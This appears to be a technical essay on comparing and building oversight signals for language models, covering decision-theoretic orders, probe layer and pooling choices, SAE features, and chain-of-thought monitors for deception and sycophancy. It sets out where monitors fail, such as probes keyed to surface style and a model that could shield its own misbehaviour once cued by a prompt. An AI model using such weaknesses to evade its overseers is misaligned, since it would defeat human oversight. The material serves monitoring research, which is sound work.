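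Bertschinger and Rauh then give two signals whose bodies overlap in a shape with triangular faces. Each corner of the overlap corresponds to a simple two-reading signal that both original signals dominate. A least upper bound of these simple signals would need a body that exactly matched the overlap, and no signal has such a body. An overseer can always cover a set of probes with a representation that reveals the state, but there may be no smallest representation that covers them.

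Researchers who compare whole representations often measure how similar they are. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two representations arrange the same inputs. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that linear CKA is an average over decoding tasks. A task assigns a target number to each input. Let X and Y be the two representations, with one row per input, and let w and v be the best linear readouts of the targets, with a penalty on large weights. Then

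CKA(X, Y) = E⟨Xw, Yv⟩ / √( E⟨Xw, Xw⟩ · E⟨Yv, Yv⟩ )

The angle brackets mean multiplying two sets of predictions input by input and adding up the results. The averages are over random tasks whose targets for different inputs are uncorrelated. If we penalize large predictions instead of large weights, the same average gives canonical correlation analysis (CCA), another common measure.

The average over tasks can hide a difference on the one task an overseer cares about. In the earlier example, an activation consists of two independent numbers. The first has a variance of 99, and the second has a variance of 1 and reveals deception. If another representation keeps the first number but replaces the second with unrelated noise of the same variance, the CKA between the two representations is 0.9999, although only the original contains any information about deception. CCA gives both numbers equal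 weight and returns 0.5. Both measures are symmetric, so neither shows which representation lacks the information.

Harvey and colleagues also derive the alignment on the worst possible task. This measure is too pessimistic to help, because with enough inputs there is always some target that neither representation can decode, so the worst-case alignment is then never above zero. They suggest comparing networks on a fixed set of targets as future work. An overseer who can list its tasks should make this comparison, and should measure how well each representation performs instead of how closely their predictions agree.

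### Weaker orders for particular kinds of decision

Statisticians and economists have also weakened Blackwell's order by requiring one signal to be at least as useful as another only for certain kinds of decisions. The resulting orders rank more pairs of signals, but an overseer can rely on such an order only if it covers the kinds of decisions the overseer makes.

Lehmann's order, from 1988, covers decisions in which stronger actions become more worthwhile as severity rises. For example, an overseer might log an incident, review it or halt the model, depending on whether the incident is harmless, minor or serious. The order applies only to signals with the monotone likelihood ratio property, meaning that a higher reading always shifts belief towards greater severity. In *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, Cheng and Kim (2026) rank P above Q if adding noise to P can produce Q.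 Unlike in a garbling, the noise may depend on the state, provided that it is more likely to push readings up in less severe states.

| Severity | P reads "high" | Q reads "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Minor | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Serious | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Q is the same as P except for extra false alarms on harmless incidents, so P ranks above Q in Lehmann's order. Blackwell's order does not rank them, because turning P into Q would require knowing which incidents were harmless.

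Q can be more useful than P when the decision is not graded. Suppose the three severities are equally common and the overseer must decide whether to take an incident away from a general reviewer. Removing a harmless incident gains one point because it needs no review, and removing a serious one gains one point because it needs a specialist. Removing a minor one loses two points. With P, the expected gain from removal is exactly zero after either reading, so P doesn't help. With Q, the expected gain is positive after a "high" reading, and the overseer gains about 0.03 points per incident.

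An overseer therefore has to check that its states form a scale. Honest, mistaken and deceptive answers do not form one if the overseer can pass, repair or investigate an answer and repairing a deceptive answer is as useless as passing it.

Cheng and Kim prove that a signal ranked higher in Lehmann's order never has less mutual information with the state. Blackwell's theorem describes his stronger order in two ways, by how useful a signal is for decisions and by how additional information changes beliefs. Yang and Yang (2026) prove in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* that no strictly weaker order, including Lehmann's, can keep such a matching pair of descriptions if people update by Bayes' rule. In practice, an overseer who relies on Lehmann's order can't confirm a ranking by simulating the lower signal from the higher one, because the noise depends on a state the overseer can't see.

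Yes-or-no decisions need no scale. Chen (2025), in *Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid*, considers the monotone likelihood ratio property too restrictive and proposes the linear-Blackwell order. F ranks above G in this order if it is at least as useful in every decision with two actions, however many states there are. Equivalently, the body of flag rates that Bertschinger and Rauh use is at least as large for F, in the sense that it contains G's. For signals with finitely many readings, the condition is that for every list of numbers b(θ),

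Σₓ max(0, Σ_θ b(θ) F(θ, x)) ≥ Σ_y max(0, Σ_θ b(θ) G(θ, y))

One can read b(θ) as the payoff from flagging in state θ times the probability of that state. Each side is then the best expected payoff from flagging only when it is worthwhile.

This order suits an overseer who sets several flags on the same case, such as whether to block an output, whether to notify the user and whether to exclude the case from training data. If the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each flag, a signal that is at least as good for each flag is at least as good for all of them together. Chen extends the result to ordered actions whose expected payoff always has a single peak. The choice between accepting, reviewing and blocking a report has this form if reviewing is never worse than both of the other actions.

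The guarantee can fail badly when the choice is among three unrelated actions. Bertschinger and Rauh give an example that can be adapted to an investigator who must drop one of three equally likely explanations for an incident because there is time to pursue only two. Dropping a false explanation earns one point, and dropping the true one loses five. Signal F reveals the true explanation half the time and is otherwise blank. Signal G always rules out one false explanation, chosen at random.

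F ranks above G in the linear-Blackwell order. But G always earns the investigator one point, while F earns one point when it reveals the truth and loses one on average when it is blank, for an expected payoff of 0. (Bertschinger and Rauh print −2, but the payoffs they list give 0.)

Chen uses a similar pair to argue that Blackwell's order is too strict. Even if F were blank only 1% of the time, it would not dominate G, because a blank reading can't rule anything out with certainty. At 1%, Chen's complaint is fair, since the investigator would earn 0.98 with F, and F's deficiency relative to G is only about 0.003. But when F is blank half the time, the deficiency is 0.17, and an overseer with three actions should take the lack of a Blackwell ranking seriously.

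Some decisions concern a whole population, such as whether last month's traffic contained enough deception to justify withdrawing a model. Rosenthal (2025), in *Prior-Free Blackwell*, considers a decision-maker who does not know how common each state is but sees the whole distribution of readings. Many mixes of states might produce that distribution. For each action, the decision-maker assumes whichever of these mixes gives the worst result, then picks the action whose worst result is best.

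Signal P ranks above signal Q in this order exactly when P detects every change in the mix of states that Q detects. If d is a list of changes in the states' shares, this means that every d with dP = 0 also has dQ = 0. Equivalently, PΓ = Q for some matrix Γ. Blackwell's order requires Γ to be a Markov matrix, but here its entries can be negative.

Signals 1 and 2 from the running example are therefore equally good in the prior-free order. The matrix that undoes signal 2's flips has negative entries, so an overseer can't apply it to a single reading but can apply it to a distribution of readings. If signal 2 is "high" for a share s of all answers, the share of deceptive answers is (s − 0.26)/0.48.

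A noisy signal can rank above a probe that detects honesty perfectly. One of Rosenthal's examples can be adapted to a signal that reads "low" or "medium" equally often on honest answers, "medium" or "high" equally often on mistaken ones, and always "high" on deceptive ones. An overseer can work out the shares of all three kinds of answer from the signal's distribution. The probe reveals only the share of honest answers, so a cautious overseer would have to assume that all the others might be deceptive. The probe is still better for judging whether a single answer is honest, because it is always right, while the noisy signal is right only 5/6 of the time when the three kinds are equally common.

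The prior-free order also assumes that the overseer knows the distribution and the signal's error rates exactly. An error of one percentage point in s changes the estimated share of deception by about two points with signal 2, but by 50 points with a signal that is right only 51% of the time. The order ranks these two signals as equal, so an overseer with a limited sample also needs to compare their margins of error.

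### Keeping several specialised representations

None of these orders ranks the honesty probe against the deception probe. Both questions are yes-or-no and fit a scale from honest to deceptive. Across a population, each probe misses a change in the mix that the other detects. But an overseer may be able to keep both and use whichever suits the question.

Wang studies when such a set is at least as useful as a single general representation for every decision. The overseer learns which decision it must make, then chooses one source from the set and reads only that one. The comparison would be different if the overseer read several sources together, because it would then depend on how their errors are related.

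Wang proves that two sources p₁ and p₂ are together at least as useful as q in every decision exactly when some tagged mixture of them, with one fixed weight, Blackwell-dominates q. In a tagged mixture, one source is chosen at random, with fixed probabilities that don't depend on the state, and the observer sees both its reading and its name, which is the tag. The tag matters because the same reading can mean different things from different sources.

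The simple direction is that if a tagged mixture is at least as useful as q, so is the better of its two sources. The mixture's value is the weighted average of the sources' values, so it can't exceed the value of the better one.

For the other direction, suppose that every weight fails in some decision. A separation argument then gives a finite bundle of decisions, each with its own weight, on which q does better than every mixture, including p₁ and p₂ themselves. The bundle is itself a decision, in which the overseer uses one reading to choose an action for each part, so the set does worse than q in at least one decision.

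We can use the theorem to compare a portfolio of probes with a general-purpose representation. Suppose that 70% of the time a general signal reveals whether an answer is honest, mistaken or deceptive, and that it is otherwise blank. The three states are again equally likely, and each correct reply earns one point.

| Task | Honesty probe | Deception probe | General signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it honest? | 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
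| Is it deceptive? | 0.67 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Is it mistaken? | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Is it honest, and is it deceptive? (average score, one source for both) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The pair of probes is better for each of the two questions it was built for, taken alone. It is worse for the question about mistakes, which neither probe was built to answer, and when one source must answer both original questions about the same case. By the deficiency version of Wang's theorem, the pair's largest possible shortfall is 0.23 for payoffs between 0 and 1, which is exactly its loss on the question about mistakes.

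Even with a perfect probe for mistakes added, the probes would not dominate the general signal. An overseer who draws one of the three probes at random gets a perfect answer to one yes-or-no question, but learns the exact state only a third of the time. The three probes therefore dominate a general signal only if that signal reveals the state at most a third of the time. Otherwise, the general signal is better when the overseer must name the state or abstain and wrong answers are penalized very heavily.

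When signals have finitely many readings, an overseer can test a portfolio with the same kind of linear program that tests ordinary dominance, adding the mixture's weights as unknowns.

Testing one decision at a time can be misleading, especially when decisions are graded. Wang gives an example with four ordered states in which, for every graded decision, at least one of two specialised signals does as well as a general one, but no fixed mixture of the two matches the general signal on every decision. To match it on one decision, the mixture must use the first specialised signal at least two thirds of the time, and to match it on another, at most one third. If one signal must serve both decisions with equal weight, the better specialised signal yields about 0.36 and the general signal yields 0.40.

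The theorem fails here because a combination of graded decisions is not necessarily a graded decision. An overseer who tests only separate escalation decisions could conclude that two probes can replace a general representation, and then do worse when a single reading has to trigger several responses.

A portfolio of probes works well when the overseer knows its questions in advance and can consult a different probe for each. A general representation is safer when questions may arise that no probe covers, or when one reading must inform several actions. Comparing the two matters most when the general representation is compressed, as a text description is, because a raw activation is already at least as informative as the output of any probe that reads it.

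Storage also affects the choice. An overseer who keeps the activations can train a new probe when a new question comes up and apply it to old cases. If only the scores are kept, the overseer is limited to the questions already scored for those cases.

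## Choosing the layer and the probe

An overseer training a probe has to choose a layer, the token positions to read, a way of combining them and a kind of predictor. Blackwell's order is little help with these choices, because it never ranks a probe score above the activations it comes from. But an overseer who can use only simple predictors, or who has few labelled cases, may do much better with the right garbling of the activations than with the activations themselves.

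### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. A predictor f takes a representation X and gives a probability to each value of the state Y. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest average log loss that the family can approach:

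H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f\[X\](Y) ]

Without a representation, the predictor has to state the same probabilities in every case, and the lowest loss is H_V(Y | ∅). The V-information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The definition requires that a predictor can always ignore X, which a linear probe can do by setting its weights to zero. V-information is therefore never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information.

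Processing a representation can't increase its mutual information with the state, but it can increase its V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computation could decrypt it, so it has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does. A program that analyses ordinary language would get almost nothing from the encrypted version.

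Suppose bit a is 1 if the model represents a statement as true, and bit b is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The model is insincere when the bits differ, so insincerity is the exclusive-or of a and b. Assume the bits are independent and each is 1 half the time. A linear probe estimates the probability of insincerity as 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s is a weighted sum of the bits plus a constant.

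| a | b | Insincere? | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | c |
| 1 | 1 | No | w₁ + w₂ + c |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | w₁ + c |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | w₂ + c |

The two sincere cases have an average score of c + (w₁ + w₂)/2, and so do the two insincere ones. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so replacing all four scores with this average never increases the loss. A probe that gives every case the same score does best by predicting 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. An overseer who sees neither bit has the same loss, so the linear probe extracts 0 bits. If a later layer computes a feature that is 1 when the bits differ, a linear probe with a large enough weight on this feature can get its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so it extracts 1 bit.

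The raw bits are still useful for some decisions. The linear rule "flag unless both bits are 0" is right in three cases out of four. V-information doesn't reflect this because a logistic probe that favors the correct label in those three cases gives it such a low probability in the fourth that the average log loss exceeds 1 bit. Like mutual information, V-information measures the value of a representation for one particular decision.

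A shortage of labels is another reason to prefer a garbling. With ten labelled cases and an activation of 4,096 numbers, infinitely many linear probes fit the labels perfectly, and most are useless on new cases. If earlier processing has reduced the activation to one relevant number, ten cases may be enough to set a threshold. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating V-information from a sample. For common families of predictors, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, and it is larger for richer families. The bound is also loose. For linear predictions of a numerical target, with inputs and targets of length at most 1, 10,000 cases guarantee an error below about 0.3, even though the V-information itself can't exceed 0.5.

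### Deficiency with restricted simulators

Deficiency can also account for a reader's limits. Akdemir keeps Le Cam's definition but restricts the simulators to a given class, such as programs that finish within a fixed time.

In the two-bit example, the pair and the feature are equally good in Blackwell's sense for detecting insincerity, because the feature is a function of the pair, and an overseer who knows the feature can toss a coin to produce a pair with the right probabilities. Now suppose the overseer may use only linear rules and a coin to choose between them. "Flag unless both bits are 0" is wrong in half of the sincere cases, and "flag only if a is 1 and b is 0" misses half of the insincere ones. Using each rule half the time gives an error of 1/4 in both states. Every linear rule gets at least one of the four cases wrong, so no mixture has a smaller average error. The pair therefore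 has a restricted deficiency of 1/4 relative to the feature, while the feature has a deficiency of 0 relative to the pair.

Ordinary deficiency limits the loss in every decision because an overseer can run the simulator and then apply any rule designed for the other signal. A limited overseer may be unable to run the combined procedure even when it can run each step separately. For example, "at least one bit is 1" and "both bits are 1" are both linear rules, and subtracting the second result from the first shows whether the bits differ. Together, the two steps make a small neural network, which an overseer limited to linear rules can't use. Akdemir also notes that an efficient simulator doesn't make a slow decision rule fast.

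Restricted deficiency also doesn't guarantee that training will find the simulator. Even if the permitted class contains a good one, finding it may take more labelled cases than anyone has, so choosing the layer and probe remains mostly a matter of experiment.

### Choosing a layer

Layers that are equally informative to an ideal reader can still differ in how easily a simple probe can use them. Later layers may have computed a feature that earlier layers contained only in pieces, like the two bits. The last few layers may be harder to probe again, because by then the network is computing its next-token prediction.

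Layers in the middle or somewhat later often work best. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary probes on Google's Gemma-2-9B worked best at layer 20. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that a layer about three quarters of the way through a version of ChatGPT-4o was roughly optimal.

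These results are only a reasonable starting point for another task. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best layer depended on the behaviour and the data. They also added each probe's direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour, and the best layer for this was sometimes well before the best layer for detection. An overseer who wants a detector therefore shouldn't choose the layer by how strongly steering there changes behaviour.

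Picking the best of many layers can make a probe look better than it is. Suppose probes on 40 layers all have a true AUC of 0.80, and the measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest measured AUC would be about 0.86 on average. Measurements at neighbouring layers share test cases, so the real inflation is smaller, but the overseer should still choose the layer on one set of cases and report the result on another. A probe on the first layer is a useful control, because that layer contains little beyond the words. If it does as well as the probe on the chosen layer, the test cases give no evidence that the model's later computation helps.

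### Choosing token positions

The last token is a common choice because attention can bring information there from the whole text, but a probe there can still fail. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probes that separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in six models. In five of them, the last-token probe worked best at middle to late layers. In Nemotron3-49B, it worked in only the first few layers and was near chance in the rest, so the researchers also averaged the probe's score over all the prompt's tokens. An overseer who sees a last-token probe fail should try other positions before concluding that the information is missing.

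An overseer can also prompt the model to bring the information to the last token. In a method they call prompted probing, Tillman and Mossing appended a question to each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on the last token of the combined text. This generally needed fewer labels than the other methods they tried, and it held up relatively well when they trained on English passages and tested on other languages. The extra question requires another run of the model. Unlike a probe on the original activations, it could also act as a cue for a model that acts to protect its own misbehaviour.

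Some token positions reveal the label that a probe is meant to predict. For their deception probe, Bajwa and Poesio started the same true fact under two system prompts, one describing an honest assistant and the other a deceptive one. They trained only on the tokens of the unfinished fact, which were identical in both versions, so no text-only classifier could beat chance on them. But attention could still carry information about the word "deceptive" into those tokens' activations, so the probe might have learned to detect the instruction rather than an intention to deceive. Bajwa and Poesio therefore base their conclusions on other test sets, including one in which the system prompt describes a situation that gives the assistant a reason to lie.

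### Pooling over tokens

Pooling combines information from many positions into one score or vector. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that pooling can help because a single activation compresses information from earlier tokens, so several activations together can retain a signal that none of them keeps alone. The best kind of pooling depends on how the evidence is distributed across those positions.

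Suppose a probe scores each of 1,000 tokens, with independent random noise of standard deviation 1. In one kind of bad case, a lie in one sentence raises a single token's score by 5. In another, the model plays a deceptive character throughout, which raises every token's score by 0.1. The AUCs are approximately:

| | One token raised by 5 | Every token raised by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.54 | 0.99 |
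| Highest score | 0.97 | 0.59 |

Unlike taking the highest probe score, taking the highest value of each activation dimension across tokens combines values from different tokens into one vector. This makes sense only if each dimension has a meaning of its own. Tillman and Mossing found that this kind of max-pooling substantially helped probes on SAE features but made probes on raw activations worse.

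An attention probe learns where to look. In the form that Kantamneni and colleagues used, its score is

softmax(X · q) · (X · v),

where X has one row per token, q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe reads from it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats linear, moving-average and attention probes as versions of one design, in which the probe scores positions and then aggregates the scores.

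An attention probe needs enough training data to make use of its extra flexibility. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a set-up in which attention probes trained on unbalanced data were consistently worse than linear probes with mean pooling. Its explanation is that an attention probe has to learn which tokens matter as well as what to read from them, and rare positive cases give it little to learn from. When standard probes were trained and tested on the same model, attention probes performed almost as well as linear ones. The control for an attention probe is a mean-pooled linear probe trained on the same cases.

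Irrelevant tokens can also weaken a pooled signal. Bajwa and Poesio left out formatting tokens that were the same in every conversation because these made up 53% of a training example in their high-stakes data.

### Linear and more powerful probes

There are several ways to fit a linear probe. The simplest subtracts the average activation on harmless cases from the average on bad ones, then scores a new case by how far its activation lies along the resulting direction. Logistic regression instead searches for the direction that best separates the labels. Earlier studies suggested that logistic regression is better for detection and the difference of averages is better for changing behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio found this pattern for deception and high-stakes situations, but the reverse for sycophancy.

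A nonlinear probe can use evidence that a linear one misses, as the exclusive-or shows. But a nonlinear probe that detects insincerity from the two separate bits has compared them itself, and the model may never have done so. A powerful enough probe could even reconstruct the conversation from the first layer and judge it from scratch, in which case its success would show only that insincerity can be detected from the text.

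This doesn't matter to an overseer who only wants good decisions and whose future cases resemble the training cases, but it matters a great deal if the state concerns the model's own processing. Suppose the overseer wants to detect statements that the model represents as false, and most of the labelled examples of such statements are also factually false. A powerful probe might learn to check facts, and would then also flag false statements that the model represents as true. A probe that has learned the task itself is also likely to work only on the topics in its training data, whereas a probe that reads the model's own conclusion can draw on everything the model has learned.

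An overseer can test how much a probe memorises by training it on shuffled labels. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can fit any labels for up to 4,097 cases, barring exact coincidences, so perfect accuracy on the training cases is uninformative. With shuffled training labels, accuracy on fresh cases should fall to chance. If it doesn't, information has leaked from the training set to the test set. A stricter control gives each question one random label and keeps it wherever that question recurs. A probe that does well on this control is recognising questions, and the overseer must keep each question entirely in one set. Tillman and Mossing split their data this way when detecting wrong answers, because they had several answers to each question.

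Text-only baselines test whether a probe needs the activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones using last-layer activations at the last token. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on prompts from the datasets they were trained on. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%.

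The baseline shows that the words were enough, but not that the probes relied on them. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the harmful content and keeping the sentence structure, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a how-to question. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless prompts to remove their distinctive form, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned to recognise a style of request. Their accuracy on harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets was below 45%.

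Much of the problem probably comes from the training data. The harmless prompts came from different collections than the harmful ones, so the two sets differed in form as well as content. Training on harmless prompts with the same structure as the harmful ones would have encouraged the probe to rely on other differences.

### Why probes favour simple features

The way networks store features may make such shortcuts more likely. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features of their inputs and compared how strongly each one appeared in the activations. Simpler features and those learned earlier tended to be represented more strongly, even when the network had learned all of the features equally well. A feature's strength in the activations is therefore a poor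 guide to its importance in the computation.

This bias can carry over to a probe. Most training methods penalise large weights, often in proportion to their squares. If one feature is a tenth as large as another, the probe needs ten times the weight to get the same change in score from it, and a squared penalty is then 100 times as large. If a strong feature for the word "lie" and a weak feature for an intention to mislead predict deception equally well in the training cases, the probe will rely almost entirely on the word. An overseer can counter this by including training cases where honest answers mention lying and deceptive answers don't.

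Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A single SAE feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and human texts with a space. Logistic regression on the raw activations had picked up the same difference.

### Raw activations or SAE features

SAE features could help a limited reader. If a few features match the state, a probe needs fewer labels to find them. An SAE's encoder is also nonlinear, so it can compute some things a linear probe can't. For example, if it had one feature for "a without b" and another for "b without a", a linear probe could detect insincerity by adding them. But SAE training doesn't ensure that such features will appear.

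Kantamneni and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison, with 113 yes-or-no datasets. They selected the SAE features that differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five methods on raw activations, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks. To avoid choosing methods by their test results, they simulated a practitioner who picks the best method for each dataset on validation data. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the results on test data.

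With plenty of balanced data, adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test AUC, and validation favoured an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. There was no average gain with as few as two training examples, or with classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%. A single SAE probe also did no better overall than logistic regression when some labels were wrong or when the test data differed from the training data. In a dataset where the task was to detect the phrase "living room", an SAE feature for living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

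Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes in 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to pooling, using 60 of their datasets:

| Comparison | Share of datasets on which SAE probes won |
|---|---|
| Last-token SAE probes against last-token baselines | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled SAE probes against last-token baselines | 19.6% |
| Either kind of SAE probe against last-token and attention-pooled baselines | 8.7% |

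Much of the apparent advantage of SAEs came from reading more tokens than the baseline did.

Tillman and Mossing reached a more favourable conclusion about SAE probes on ChatGPT-4o, using an SAE with 512,000 features. Max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token probes on raw activations at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers, but not at classifying the sentiment of film reviews from few labels. They did not test attention probes on raw activations, a stronger baseline that might have narrowed the gap here too. The SAE probes sometimes generalised worse than the raw-activation probes to new types of text.

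In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) agree that the choice of baseline matters. They add that pooling can't explain every disagreement, because some studies that used it still reached opposite conclusions. Settling the matter would require a comparison that uses the same model, data, feature selection and classifier throughout. Newer SAEs may also do better, though the slight improvement over time that Kantamneni and colleagues saw across eight designs was not statistically significant.

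An overseer with a clear target should therefore start with a pooled probe on raw activations and switch to SAE features only if they perform better on held-out cases. The case for SAE features is stronger when the overseer wants to inspect what a probe relies on. But an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is absent, since Lamsiyah and colleagues note that one concept can be spread over several features or absorbed into a more specific one.

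### When bad cases are scarce

Overseers often have thousands of harmless cases and only a few confirmed bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the extra harmless cases (negatives) improve a probe. They trained probes on spam emails and on dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with either equal numbers of positives and negatives or all the negatives available (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The table gives the average gain from the extra negatives for the five probes with the highest AUC, including the change in the share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

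| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUC | Gain in share caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 |

The extra negatives helped most when positives were scarce. But when Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the spam probes to text messages, the probes trained with extra negatives caught 3 to 6 percentage points less spam at the same false-alarm rate. A probe trained on thousands of harmless emails may learn a lot that applies only to emails.

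They also asked a language model to write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated text. Some of the generated examples were also nearly identical. The control is to test only on real cases.

These results are encouraging but come from fairly easy tasks. The researchers kept only cases in which the model itself answered correctly, and any language model will already have learned the concept of spam. A new kind of misalignment might be much harder to learn from three examples, especially if all three come from the same incident.

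### Hard tasks about the chain of thought

A fair test of probes should also include tasks on which reading the transcript isn't enough. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine such tasks on the Alignment Forum in 2026, mostly about reasoning by the open model Qwen3-32B. They compared linear, attention and SAE probes with GPT-5.2, which read the chain of thought with either no examples or a few. They also included TF-IDF, a text-only method that trains a logistic regression on word frequencies, weighted toward distinctive words. They tested each method on both in-distribution data and data from a different domain.

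One task was to predict whether Qwen would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. To label each case, the researchers cut the reasoning off at some point and generated 50 continuations. They counted a case as positive if at least 45 of the 50 stopped soon, as negative if at least 45 went on for much longer, and discarded the rest. Longer reasoning is more likely to be near its end, so they balanced positive and negative cases within each range of lengths. They also balanced them for each prompt.

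On this task, every kind of probe trained on other domains had an AUC above 0.90. The GPT-5.2 monitors did worse than chance, predicting that the reasoning would stop in at least 93% of cases when it actually stopped in half. The test set had only 58 cases, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Probes were not the best method on every task. In another task, the prompt included a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, which was always correct, and the detector had to determine whether the model had deferred to the professor or reached the answer independently. The main score multiplies the share of positive cases correctly flagged by the share of negative cases correctly left unflagged, with a small adjustment for this task. Random guessing scores at most 0.25, and flagging every case scores 0.

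| Method | Familiar questions | Questions about everyday physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| TF-IDF | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Testing only on familiar questions would have led an overseer to choose the monitor, but the attention probe would have been the better choice for an overseer who expected new kinds of questions.

Across the seven main tasks, TF-IDF and attention probes were both significantly above chance on unfamiliar data, and the trained methods beat the language-model monitors on average. TF-IDF reads only text, so its success suggests that much of the advantage came from training on labelled cases rather than from access to activations. The probes and TF-IDF often had thousands of examples, while the monitors had a handful at most. Ivanova and colleagues note this difference and don't conclude that probes are better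 monitors in general.

Poor thresholds also account for some of the failures. When the task was to predict how a chain of thought would affect the model's stated confidence, the attention probe scored close to zero on unfamiliar data. Its AUC was 0.6, so it still ranked cases better than chance, but the threshold chosen on familiar data no longer separated them. An overseer with a few labelled cases from the new domain could reset the threshold without retraining the probe.

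In another control, on the sycophancy task, the researchers repeatedly interrupted the model's reasoning, forced it to answer, and measured how undecided it was. This measure alone had an AUC of 0.83 on unfamiliar data, so a detector could do well by recognising uncertainty without detecting any wish to please the user.

*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a 2026 conference paper, also presents nine tasks and adds human reviewers and an AI agent with interpretability tools. Human reviewers and language-model monitors often did no better than chance, and no method was best on every task. The researchers then used only familiar data to decide how to combine all the methods. On unfamiliar data, the combination beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks.

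## Giving the representation to a person or a language model as text

A probe tests for something chosen in advance. An overseer who wants to know why a model behaved strangely may not yet know what to test for, and a text description of the model's activations might give them ideas. The usefulness of the text also depends on its reader, who may be a person or another language model.

### Three ways to turn an activation into text

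Sparse autoencoder features need labels before anyone can read them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, gave the language model Qwen3-14B passages on which a feature was highly active and asked it to describe in one or two sentences what the passages had in common. A reader then sees the labels of the few most important features in a case. The list of features is fixed, so the reader learns nothing about properties that have no feature. A label may also be too broad or wrong.

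An NLA writes a new description for each activation. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version, the describing model receives the activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes four or five short snippets. They first trained it to imitate another language model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions from which the NLA's second model could rebuild the activation. In early experiments without the summaries, the descriptions in some runs became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising.

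An Activation Oracle answers questions about an activation. Denamganaï explains that it is trained to answer questions with known answers, such as ones about a hidden system prompt, and to predict nearby tokens. An overseer can ask an oracle directly about the property of interest, but the question also helps the oracle make a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

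All three methods lose information, but they can still increase V-information, the information that a limited reader can extract.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues distinguish how much an explanation could help a decision from how much it actually helps. Let X be everything the reader can see about a case without the explanation, Z the explanation, and A the decision the reader would make unaided. R(·) is the best expected payoff an ideal reader could get from the evidence in brackets, and R(∅) is that payoff when the reader knows only the base rate.

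| Value | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(∅) | The most that any reader could gain from the case |
| Complementary | R(X) − R(A) | What is left to gain after the reader's own judgement |
| Behavioural | Average payoff with the explanation minus average payoff without it | The effect on real decisions |

The theoretic value does not depend on the explanation. If Z is computed from X, it is a garbling of X, and an ideal reader who has X gains nothing from it. One can compare explanations by the value each would have alone, R(Z) − R(∅), or the value each would add to the reader's judgement, R(A, Z) − R(A).

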